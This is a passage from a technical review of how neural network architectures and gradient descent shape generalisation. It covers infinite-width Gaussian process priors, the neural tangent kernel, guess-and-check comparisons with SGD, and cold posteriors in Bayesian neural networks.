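The correlation rises because ReLU outputs are never negative, so any two inputs share some positive activity. Even opposite inputs, which start at a correlation of −1, reach 0 after one layer and then follow the same sequence as inputs at right angles.

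Nearby inputs start with a correlation near 1 and keep it, so a random network of this kind rarely gives them very different outputs. The prior therefore favours smooth functions over rapidly varying ones. Adding layers pushes the correlation between every pair of inputs towards 1, which makes nearly constant functions more likely, in line with the 2019 proof by Mingard and colleagues.

Too much depth ruins the prior because it gives every pair of inputs almost the same correlation. The kernel then hardly distinguishes a test image's near neighbours from other training images, and Lee and colleagues (2017) saw accuracy fall towards chance. Tanh networks with large weights become chaotic instead, and Lee and colleagues got their best results near the boundary between these two regimes.

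The kernel also makes Bayesian prediction exact when the outputs are numbers. Suppose a network with three hidden layers has one training input, with target 1, and the prior variance of every output is 1. For a test input at right angles to the training input, the posterior has mean 0.605 and variance 1 − 0.605² = 0.63. With many training examples, the prediction is a weighted sum of their targets, with weights found by solving a system of linear equations, one per example. This directly gives the average prediction of all the infinitely wide networks that guess-and-check would accept. Researchers usually treat classification the same way, with a numerical target for each class.

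### Weight sharing disappears from the prior

In a convolutional network, each set of shared weights is a filter, its responses across the image form a channel, and a wide network is one with many channels. Novak and colleagues proved that these networks also become Gaussian processes when they have infinitely many channels. They compared them with locally connected networks, which process the same small patches but use separate weights at every position. Only the convolutional network is translation equivariant, meaning that if the image shifts, its internal responses shift by the same amount. Yet in the infinite limit, the two designs have the same prior unless the network pools its responses.

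This is because the final layer, without pooling, puts a separate random weight on each position. The covariance between the outputs for two images is an average over products of terms. A product of terms from two different positions contains two independent weights with mean zero, so it averages to zero, and only products from the same position remain. Their average is the same whether or not the network uses the same filter at every position.

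Global average pooling changes this by averaging each channel over all positions before the final weights apply. The kernel then includes products from different positions, which weight sharing affects. The kernel is also translation invariant, so shifting an image does not change the prediction, apart from effects at the edges.

Novak and colleagues measured how much these differences matter on CIFAR-10. The finite networks in the table all fitted every training image.

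| Architecture | Accuracy of the infinite-width prior | Accuracy of the best trained finite network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.9% | 54.5% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 67.1% | 75.2% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 77.4% | 85.2% |

The middle column involves no gradient descent, so its differences come from the priors alone. Replacing the fully connected prior with the pooled convolutional one adds 18.5 percentage points, while the same change adds 30.7 points in the trained networks. On this evidence, around 60% of the convolutional advantage is present in the prior, which supports the claim that the architecture suits photographs. The figure is approximate because the researchers had only enough computing power to evaluate one kernel with pooling.

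The middle row is harder to explain by the prior, because the trained network beats its infinite-width prior by eight points. Novak and colleagues suspect that the trained network uses the equivariance that disappears in the infinite-width limit. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* by shifting the test images. A network with 512 channels and no pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, which has no equivariance. One with 128 channels, trained with a penalty on large weights, lost accuracy much more slowly. Weight sharing without pooling therefore seems to help only when a network is far from the infinite-width limit.

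### A different kernel describes training

The kernel so far describes random networks before training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced another one for what gradient descent does in the same limit:

Θ(x, x′) = the sum, over all parameters θₚ, of ∂f(x)/∂θₚ × ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ

When gradient descent takes a small step to correct the output at x′, the output at x changes in proportion to Θ(x, x′). In an ordinary network, Θ depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width it does neither. With so many weights, each needs to change only slightly for the network to fit the data, so the output's derivatives with respect to the weights hardly change, which researchers call "lazy" training.

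In lazy training, the prediction is also a weighted sum of training targets, with Θ in place of K. *Neural Tangents* (2019), which introduced a software library for these calculations, compared such a prediction with 100 trained networks of width 2,048 and found excellent agreement. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) uses the tangent kernel to explain why very wide networks tend to learn smooth functions.

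The kernel K gives the prior, and conditioning on data with K gives the Bayesian posterior. The kernel Θ gives the outcome of gradient descent on all the layers, and its predictions are generally different. So even in the simplest limit, training is not automatically the same as Bayesian updating. Neither kernel is consistently more accurate, but Lee and colleagues (2020) found that K usually did better on images when they tuned both carefully.

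### Accuracy beside finite networks

Among fully connected networks, infinitely wide ones are often more accurate than finite ones. Lee and colleagues (2017) trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and got 55.7% accuracy with the Gaussian process, against 53.1% with the best finite ReLU network. The 2020 study found a similar gap, about 60% against 56%. But when the researchers added flipped and cropped copies of the training images, the finite network reached 69.4% and the kernel 62.4%.

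Convolutional networks with pooling usually do better at finite width. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) computed the exact tangent kernel for convolutional networks, which came within 6 percentage points of the finite version. With augmented data, Lee and colleagues (2020) narrowed the gap to about 2 points (84.8% for the prior kernel and 86.7% for the finite network).

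Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, went further by enlarging the training set twentyfold with altered copies, a form of augmentation. Their best kernel reached 91.2%, a record for kernel methods at the time, but a finite network of the same type reached 96.0%, with fewer than half as many errors. They also compared models without augmentation on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. There the kernel reached 44.7%, about the same as two modern finite networks, which reached 43.1% and 45.4%.

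These results are impressive for models whose hidden layers never adapt to the labels. But they don't completely isolate the effect of the architecture, because the altered copies add information about which changes to a photograph leave its class the same, and earlier researchers had already tuned the kernels on CIFAR-10. The calculations are also slow. Adlam and colleagues estimate that a good convolutional kernel for CIFAR-10 takes around 300 hours of GPU time, compared with less than a minute for a standard kernel.

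### What the limit leaves out

An infinitely wide network of this kind measures the similarity between two inputs with a fixed kernel. Two photographs have the same kernel value whether the task is to tell frogs from trucks or daylight from dusk. In an ordinary network, training changes the hidden layers so that they respond to whatever matters for the task, which is called feature learning. Aitchison (2019) argued in *Why bigger is not always better* that infinite Bayesian networks cannot learn features, because their settings fix the kernel in advance.

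A calculation in the appendix to the 2017 paper by Lee and colleagues helps explain what is lost in the infinite-width limit. When the weights are Gaussian, each layer of a finite network is exactly a Gaussian process given the kernel from the layer below. That kernel is an average over the hidden units, so it varies from one random network to another. The prior of a finite network is therefore a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels, and training data can shift probability towards the kernels that suit the task. As the width N grows, the variance of the kernel shrinks like 1/N. In the limit only one kernel is left, so training data can no longer change it.

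Recent theory restores feature learning without giving up infinite width. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, start from the fact that in a network of width n, the probability of an unusual kernel κ falls roughly as exp(−n·I(κ)), where I(κ) measures how unusual it is. They also multiply the weight of the training data by n, so that neither side overwhelms the other. The posterior then settles on the kernel that minimises

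I(κ) + ½ yᵀ(κ + 1)⁻¹y

where y is the list of training targets, κ is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and 1 is the identity matrix. The second term is small when the kernel makes the targets easy to fit. Papagiannouli and colleagues proved that the best kernel differs from the usual infinite-width one whenever the targets are not all zero. Their numerical tests used networks with a single hidden layer.

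Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, reached a similar result by shrinking the network's output by a further factor of √N. Tiny changes to each unit can then no longer fit the data, so the hidden layers have to adapt. They derived one adaptive kernel for Bayesian learning and another for gradient descent with a penalty on large weights. On aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, both had lower test error than the fixed kernels, except with very few training images, where adapting led to overfitting. A network with 5,000 hidden units closely matched the predictions.

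In both theories, the data count for more as the network widens, so the evidence can overcome the prior's growing certainty about the kernel. The theories describe a different limit from Neal's, and which limit a real network resembles depends on its output scale and learning rate as well as its width. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that much of the network stays as it was even in the newer limit. In its analysis, a small number of directions in the learned network adapt to the task, and fresh random draws can replace the large remainder with little effect on the output.

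Feature learning makes the calculation harder because the kernel no longer depends only on the architecture. Lauditi and colleagues have to solve a new optimisation problem for each training set and its labels to find which inputs the network will treat as similar.

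## Does gradient descent follow the architecture's prior?

An architecture's prior can explain how trained networks behave only if training preserves it. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error on the training data, rather than sampling from the posterior.

On one view, gradient descent's own bias hardly matters, because most parameter settings that fit the training data also generalise, so almost any method that finds a fit will probably find a good one. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, call this the volume hypothesis. On the other view, gradient descent's bias is decisive, because it leads to solutions that a random search would rarely find. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a widespread belief that this bias is a key reason why networks generalise.

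### Preferences that come from gradient descent

The clearest case is linear regression. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, and the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and target 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it exactly. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so gradient descent from (0, 0) moves only along that direction and ends at w = (1, 2). This is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit closest to the origin. The weights (5, 0) and (0, 2.5) fit equally well, but gradient descent can't reach them from (0, 0).

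With the same model and data, a different training algorithm can learn different weights. If each step changes only the weight with the steepest slope, training ends at (0, 2.5). For a new input (1, 0), this algorithm predicts 0, while gradient descent predicts 1.

The two views can also coincide in the same example. Suppose the starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian prior with equal variances. Gradient descent moves them along (1, 2) until they fit the data and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. The resulting weights have the same distribution as the prior conditioned on w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. For linear regression, gradient descent from a random start therefore samples from the Bayesian posterior, and the minimum-norm solution is the posterior mean.

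In classification, the corresponding result concerns the margin, the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the boundary with the largest margin. An example at distance r on the correct side contributes a loss of about exp(−‖w‖r), where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing even after the model classifies every example correctly. When ‖w‖ is 10, an example at distance 1 contributes about 22,000 times as much loss as one at distance 2, so further training mostly moves the boundary away from the nearest examples.

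Guess-and-check, which accepts any random draw that fits, has no such pull towards the middle. Take a linear classifier in the plane, with no threshold, and two positive training examples at angles of 0° and 60°. Any weight vector between −30° and 90° classifies both correctly. Guess-and-check picks uniformly from that range, while gradient descent ends at the centre, 30°. A new example at 150° is positive only if the true weight vector lies above 60°, which is a quarter of the range. If the true vector is also drawn uniformly from the range, gradient descent labels the new example correctly 3/4 of the time and guess-and-check 5/8 of the time. The prior in this example is exactly right, and gradient descent uses no extra information about the task. It does better because a central solution is a safer guess than a random one. A gap in accuracy between the two methods is therefore not enough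 to show that gradient descent's bias towards certain functions matches the task better than the prior does.

Gradient descent also tends to fit the slowly varying parts of a function (its low frequencies) before the rapidly varying ones, as Nasim Rahaman and colleagues described in 2018. In very wide networks, the neural tangent kernel splits the training error into separate patterns, each of which shrinks as exp(−λt), where t is training time and λ is larger for smoother patterns. If λ is 1 for a smooth pattern and 0.01 for a jagged one, then at t = 5 less than 1% of the smooth error remains, along with 95% of the jagged error. Stopping at that point gives a smooth function. This bias comes partly from the architecture, which determines the kernel.

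Most proofs about the optimiser's bias cover only linear models or two-layer networks, as Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) point out in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*. For deeper networks, researchers have had to compare gradient descent with random sampling by experiment.

### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They stopped each run as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, then recorded its answers on 100 test images. They treated each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of answers as a different function. They estimated how often SGD reaches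 each function by repeating the training a million times from new random weights.

For the Bayesian side, they drew a million functions from the posterior of the Gaussian process for infinitely wide networks, because guess-and-check would have taken far too long.

The two lists of functions were very similar. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for each of these typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close given that the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The agreement weakened sharply when the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones.

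| Training labels | Mean test error, SGD | Mean test error, Bayesian | Share of SGD's probability on functions that both methods found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% |
| 20% random | 13.4% | 5.8% | 24.3% |

With the noisy labels and a test set of 50 images, SGD still found nearly all the functions that were probable under the posterior. But it also found many improbable ones, and its error was more than twice as high. Mingard and colleagues attribute the difference to how unevenly the posterior distributes probability among functions. If one function occupies a vastly larger region of parameter space than the others, gradient descent probably also reaches it from more starting points. When the regions are closer in size, the details of the algorithm affect the result more.

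They found similar correlations for convolutional networks on clothing photographs, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. In the convolutional network, adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small area, made the most probable function with a single test error more likely both in the prior's prediction and as a result of training.

One reason for caution is that the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, so nobody sampled the posterior of the finite networks actually trained. Another is that the task is easy. Both methods classified about 98 of the 100 test images correctly, so their agreement mostly depended on which few they got wrong. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so two methods that tend to misclassify the same images would give similar probabilities to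 whole sets of answers. The agreement is still informative, but less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ suggests.

Training settings also had a measurable effect. With Adam, a variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order because the prior probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude. But for an engineer, more than doubling the number of mistakes is a large change. *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, a plain-language account of the research, adds that the optimiser may matter more in cases the group hadn't tested extensively, such as tanh networks in the chaotic regime.

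### Guess-and-check on real images

Chiang and colleagues ran guess-and-check itself on real images, redrawing every weight in a network uniformly from −1 to 1 until the network fitted the training images. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes at a time of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The method is possible only with very small training sets, because a classifier that labels images by coin toss fits 16 examples once in about 65,000 tries and 32 examples once in about 4 billion.

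The networks that passed did about as well on test images as SGD-trained networks with similar training loss. A ReLU network that already classifies every example correctly can lower its loss just by enlarging its weights, so Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer's weights before calculating the loss, then sorted the networks into bins by that loss. They acknowledge in slides about the study that SGD would have done much better without the bins, because most of the guess-and-check networks had higher losses.

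Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found a problem with how the SGD networks were initialized. Initial weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network, so its outputs are large too. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, its loss is tiny and the gradients nearly vanish, so SGD effectively stops with the decision boundary still close to some of the examples.

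Peleg and Hein generated 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess-and-check, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, the standard method, which scales each layer's weights to the layer's size, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check didn't improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its predicted class. The two methods had therefore performed similarly largely because the original starting weights made SGD less accurate.

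They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fit the training images perfectly, yet further training improved test accuracy in almost every case, to about the level SGD reaches from its usual starting point. Solutions as good as SGD's must therefore be a small minority of those that fit the 16 images.

The loss bins caused another problem, because the rescaling that Chiang and colleagues used treats networks of different widths differently. They had reported that, within a bin, guess-and-check did better in wider networks. When Peleg and Hein replaced the rescaling with an estimate of how quickly the network's output can change as its input changes, the trend reversed. They then dropped the bins and compared average accuracy. As networks became wider, SGD improved while guess-and-check stayed about the same. The chance that a random network fits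 the training images didn't change with width either. They found this pattern in LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network.

Adding layers, by contrast, made guess-and-check worse, and SGD either got worse too or stayed level. Peleg and Hein conclude that in these experiments the benefit of width comes from SGD, while the harm from depth comes from the architecture.

### What the disagreement turns on

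Part of the disagreement is about what needs explaining. With 16 training images and no gradients, guess-and-check reaches 82.8% accuracy, about 70% of the way from chance (50% with two classes) to SGD's 96.3%. The prior therefore explains most of why an overparameterised network generalises at all. But SGD makes fewer than a quarter as many mistakes (3.7% against 17.2%), and that difference is too large to leave out when explaining why trained networks are as accurate as they are.

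More data should also improve the typical random fit and reduce how much difference the optimiser can make. A function that is wrong on 17% of images has a 5% chance of fitting 16 random examples, so many such functions will fit a training set of that size. Its chance of fitting 600 examples is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹, so functions like that could dominate the posterior only if the prior favoured them by an enormous factor.

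Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, using all ten classes of MNIST or of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. Guess-and-check would take far too long at that size. To make the count feasible, they used small convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, restricted every weight to −1 or 1, and applied the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and estimates how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. It raises the estimate for each combination it visits and tends to avoid combinations with high estimates. Eventually it visits them all about equally often, and the estimates then give the relative number of settings for each combination.

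This shows the test accuracy that guess-and-check would most often reach if it could run long enough. Pakman and colleagues found that the advantage of gradient-based training over such sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. They suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used larger training sets. In many of Yang and colleagues' models, the most common test performance among weights that fit the training data well matched or beat that of carefully tuned SGD, though in one example SGD did better once the network was wide enough. This explanation is plausible, but 600 images is still a small training set, and networks with two-valued weights are unusual.

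Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on training sets of different sizes and measured the region of parameter space around each solution in which the loss on a small training set stays low. They did this by moving away from the solution in 500 random directions and recording how far they could go. Solutions from large training sets also fitted the small set and generalised far better, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they occupied much smaller regions than solutions from the small set. Good solutions therefore exist even with few examples, but are hard to find. Adding examples shrinks nearly all the regions, and those of the poorer solutions shrink faster. The method measures one region at a time, so it can't show whether many small regions of similar quality add up to a large volume. On a spiral-shaped classification problem and modular arithmetic, training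 sometimes found the solutions with smaller regions.

Pakman and colleagues also argue that volume is not a basic explanation, because whether a solution generalises depends on the test examples. A claim that generalising solutions fill most of the space is therefore partly a claim about the data. They treat large volumes as a consequence of the prior's preference for simple functions, which researchers can measure without a test set.

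### Small networks inside large ones

Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) also argue mathematically that random fits should generalise. They consider data that a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, labels perfectly. Guess-and-check then fits a larger network, of width W and depth D, to the same data.

A large network with D layers of W units can copy a small one with D layers of w units by using w units in each layer. The weights into those units have to take particular values, including zeros that block signals from the other units. Each of the w units has W incoming weights, so this fixes about wWD weights, and the rest can take any value. If w is 10, W is 1,000 and D is 10, the large network has about 10 million weights, and only about 100,000 of them need particular values. So if one small network fits the data, a huge number of large networks compute the same function.

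Suppose each weight can take q different values. A random large network then computes the same function as the small one with probability at least roughly q^(−wWD). A function with test error above t fits n random examples with probability below e^(−tn), so the functions with error above t that fit all n examples have, on average, a total prior probability below e^(−tn). Once tn is well above wWD × ln q, most of the prior probability left after training belongs to networks with error below t. A random network that fits the examples therefore has error at most about wWD × ln q / n. A standard count would replace wWD with the total number of weights, W²D, which is a hundred times larger in this example.

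This argument needs a finite list of values for each weight, since a continuous random weight has zero probability of hitting any exact value. In *Deep lifts*, Sunil Madhow and Yu-Xiang Wang extended it to weights drawn uniformly from an interval. Their large networks only have to copy the small one approximately. Small deviations can grow from layer to layer, which adds a factor of d, and the error is then at most of the order of

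wdWD / n

This leaves out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the number of inputs and outputs. The result assumes ReLU networks, independent training inputs and correct labels. It also assumes that some small network matches the true function to within half the permitted tolerance on every possible input. The large network must be wider than the small one and at least as deep. "Error" means the probability that an output is off by more than the tolerance.

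Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to alter m of the labels by a bounded amount. The learner has to fit the altered labels too, and the bound becomes W(wD + m)d / n. To prove this, they add a few units to the small network to memorise the altered labels, then apply the same argument to the combined network. If a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong and the depth grows with the data, the error is at most about Wε. For a network of width 1,000, this bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

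These theorems support the volume hypothesis only if a small network can account for the data, and they don't establish that one can for photographs or sentences. The bounds also grow with W, though more slowly than the number of weights, so they don't explain why wider networks often do better under SGD.

Yoshida and colleagues proved a stronger result under stricter conditions. If the labels are exact and the network can represent the true function, a random fit has zero error once the number of examples exceeds the dimension of the parameter space minus the dimension of the set of perfect solutions. Roughly, each example adds an equation, and after enough equations only perfect solutions remain. Extra parameters don't necessarily increase the number of examples needed, because they can also enlarge the set of perfect solutions. The theorem covers smooth activation functions such as tanh,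 but not ReLU.

### Where guess-and-check provably fails

Theorists can analyse both methods in a simple test case, matrix factorisation. The model is a product of matrices, in effect a neural network without activation functions, and the task is to recover a matrix from a few measurements of it. Recovery is possible only if the matrix has some structure, usually low rank, which means that every row is a combination of a few basic rows.

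For example, suppose a two-by-two matrix has top row (1, 2) and a bottom row that starts with 2. If the matrix has rank one, its rows are multiples of each other, so the missing entry is 4. If the matrix is instead the product of two random matrices with N hidden units between them, each entry is a sum of N independent terms. As N grows, the entries become independent Gaussians, by the same central limit theorem that turns wide networks into Gaussian processes. The three known entries then carry no information about the fourth, so guess-and-check fills it with a random number centred on zero.

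Theorists have proved that the generalisation of guess-and-check falls to chance as the width grows, while gradient descent is known to generalise in the same setting. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) cites several proofs that gradient descent leads linear networks to low-rank approximations. Here the optimiser clearly adds a bias that the prior lacks.

Adding depth reverses the result. A random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many of them compounds the difference. If each layer stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, the ratio after 20 layers would be over 3,000. The product of many random matrices is therefore close to rank one, so given the three known entries, the fourth must be near 4. In the limit of infinite depth, guess-and-check generalises perfectly.

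Depth helps here but hurt in Peleg and Hein's experiments, where deeper random networks were less likely to fit the training images. Depth changed the prior in both cases, but a bias towards low rank suits a low-rank target, while the deeper networks' bias was less suited to small sets of digits. The effect of width also differs. In their experiments, the performance of guess-and-check stayed level as width increased. Knowing that a network is wide or overparameterised is not enough to predict whether the optimiser will matter.

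### Measuring the optimiser's bias directly

Comparisons with guess-and-check show how large the optimiser's effect is, but not what form it takes. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to express this effect as a penalty that an engineer could have added to the loss.

Suppose a model has one weight w and a loss of ½(w − 3)², and training stops early at w = 2. The slope of the loss there is −1, so w = 2 would be the minimum if the loss also included a penalty with a slope of +1 at that point. A penalty of ½λw² has slope λw, which gives λ = 0.5. Stopping at w = 2 therefore has the same effect as penalising large weights with strength 0.5. In a network with many weights, each weight gives one such equation, and Rudoler and colleagues fit the strengths of one or more candidate penalties by regression. They can also apply the method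 during training, by comparing each actual update with the one that the full training loss would have produced.

The method recovered penalties that were added on purpose. It also reproduced the known result that stopping gradient descent early acts like a penalty on squared weights. It was then used to estimate the effect of dropout, which switches off random units during training, in deep networks where no formula is available. The proposed check on an estimate is to train without dropout, add the estimated penalty to the loss instead, and see whether training leads to the same weights.

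The estimate depends on which penalties the researcher thinks to include, and a close fit doesn't guarantee that retraining will recover the original network. The minimum-norm case is also a problem. When gradient descent uses all the data at every step and runs until it fits exactly, the final slope is zero and every update follows the loss, so neither version of the method has a deviation to measure, even though gradient descent has chosen one of infinitely many exact fits.

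## How does the implicit prior compare with one chosen by a Bayesian?

Guess-and-check separates an architecture's prior from the effects of gradient descent, but it works only with a handful of images. Bayesian statisticians have an older approach that can handle more data. They state a prior on the weights, update it with the data and predict from the updated distribution. If an architecture's prior suits photographs and text, their predictions should be accurate.

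### Averaging over networks

To build a Bayesian neural network, a modeller first chooses a prior p(w) over the weights w. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels D. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

For a new input x, the modeller averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighting each by its posterior probability:

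p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

Suppose only two networks have noticeable posterior probability, 0.6 and 0.4. For a new photograph, the first gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.2. The average weighted by posterior probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Using only the more probable network would give 0.9 and ignore the second network's much lower estimate.

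The usual prior is an independent Gaussian on each weight, with mean zero and variance α². Its logarithm is −‖w‖²/(2α²) plus a constant, so ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights searches for the most probable weights under the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov describe standard training as a crude form of Bayesian inference that puts all the posterior probability on one setting of the weights.

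### What a Gaussian on the weights assumes

A Gaussian prior over parameters implies very little about which functions are likely until the modeller also chooses an architecture. Suppose a and b are independent Gaussian draws. The formula ax + b then gives straight lines, while a sin x + b cos x gives waves that repeat every 2π. The parameters have the same distribution in both cases, but the only function both formulas can produce is the one that equals zero everywhere. Wilson and Izmailov go further and write that a prior over parameters "in isolation, has no meaning".

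Wilson and Izmailov's distinction between the functions a model can express and how it spreads probability over them therefore applies to the architecture and the weight distribution together. A model limited to straight lines and one limited to waves differ in what they can express. Large networks can express almost any function, so how they spread probability matters more, and some evidence suggests that a plain Gaussian over the weights gives convolutional networks a useful spread. Wilson and Izmailov drew random weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and fed it handwritten digits. Its outputs for two images of the same digit were more strongly correlated than its outputs for different digits, at every weight scale they tried. They also cite a test by Zhang and colleagues, in which passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network raised a simple classifier's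 accuracy from 54% to 71%. Penalising large weights, which corresponds to a narrower Gaussian, added only another 2 points.

The variance α² mostly sets the size of the outputs, and a modest amount of data corrects a poor choice. The covariance between outputs determines, for example, whether a shifted photograph gets nearly the same output as the original. Wilson and Izmailov expect this covariance to still influence predictions even with very large data sets.

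### Posteriors that predict better when sharpened

If the prior and likelihood are right and the computation is exact, no other use of the same data should predict better on average. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that Bayesian neural networks fell short of this standard. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaled it to sum to one. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower T gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the weights that were already most probable. In the two-network example, T = 0.1 changes the odds from 3 to 2 into about 58 to 1. This temperature has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and narrowing the Gaussian prior.

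Wenzel and colleagues tested ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with residual connections, on CIFAR-10, and a network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers on film reviews. To sample from the posterior, they added noise to gradient descent so that, in the long run, the weights visited each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. At temperature T = 1, both Bayesian networks predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. On CIFAR-10, predictions improved markedly once T was below 0.1 and stayed good down to 0.0001. On the reviews, the best temperatures were between 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1. Several earlier groups had also sharpened their posteriors, one of them because of a programming error.

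They then tested whether the sampler or the prior was at fault. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, their sampler agreed with a more exact method and T = 1 was best, so the sampler seemed sound. The prior seemed less sound. When a ResNet-20's weights were drawn from a Gaussian of variance 1, the network typically put nearly all the CIFAR-10 photographs into the same few classes, which doesn't match what anyone believes about photographs.

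Wilson and Izmailov replied that these lopsided draws only show that the variance was too large. The average over many draws was close to even across the classes, and the imbalance disappeared once the network had seen some data. That answers the complaint about the draws, but it doesn't explain the cold posteriors, because Wenzel and colleagues still saw the effect at every variance they tried. Wilson and Izmailov also argued that sharpening is reasonable, since every model is wrong in some way and a modeller should allow for that.

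### Is the prior to blame?

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior far more carefully than anyone had before. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over a landscape whose low points are the most probable weights. The method uses all the training data at every step and rejects some moves to correct for errors in the simulation. The CIFAR-10 run used 512 specialised processors and as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data.

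| Method, all with the same architecture | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, T = 1 | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| One network trained with SGD | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Average of 50 networks trained with SGD | 88.5% | 77.0% |

At T = 1, the Bayesian average beat a single SGD network by about 6 points. Averaging 50 separately trained networks recovered 5 of those points, so most of the gain comes from averaging rather than from sampling the exact posterior. On images with added blur, noise and other damage, the Bayesian average lost its advantage, and lowering the temperature helped. A prior that works well for one collection of photographs can therefore work poorly for a slightly different one.

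None of these runs used data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had used it on CIFAR-10, and when Izmailov and colleagues turned it off in the original code, the advantage of cold posteriors disappeared. Augmented images carry extra information that the standard likelihood doesn't include, and a lower temperature partly makes up for that. But augmentation can't explain the film-review result, because that experiment didn't use any. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy there, but they had changed both the sampler and the prior, whose variance was 1/40 instead of 1.

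Another explanation is that the likelihood is wrong. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, points out that benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 contain carefully selected images. Suppose their creators keep a photograph only if five people independently give it the same label. If each person says "frog" with probability p, all five say it with probability p⁵. A standard classifier uses p, but the selected data require p⁵, which is the likelihood at T = 1/5. On this account, the labels are cleaner than the model assumes, and sharpening corrects the mismatch. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) describes work in which a likelihood that assumes cleaner labels greatly reduced the effect.

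In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) tested the Gaussian prior by replacing it with priors designed to resemble the weights of ordinary networks trained with SGD. In fully connected networks, very large weights were more common than under a Gaussian (heavy tails). In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a filter tended to be similar. Their prior for convolutional filters therefore gave two weights at distance d a correlation of e⁻ᵈ, which is 0.37 for adjacent weights and 0.06 for opposite corners of a 3 × 3 filter.

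For fully connected networks on handwritten digits and clothing photographs, heavy-tailed priors improved accuracy and removed the benefit of cooling, which suggests that cooling had helped because the Gaussian prior was a poor choice. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, the correlated prior also improved accuracy, but the benefit of cooling grew slightly. That benefit nearly vanished when Fortuin and colleagues stopped augmenting the data, which matches what Izmailov and colleagues had found.

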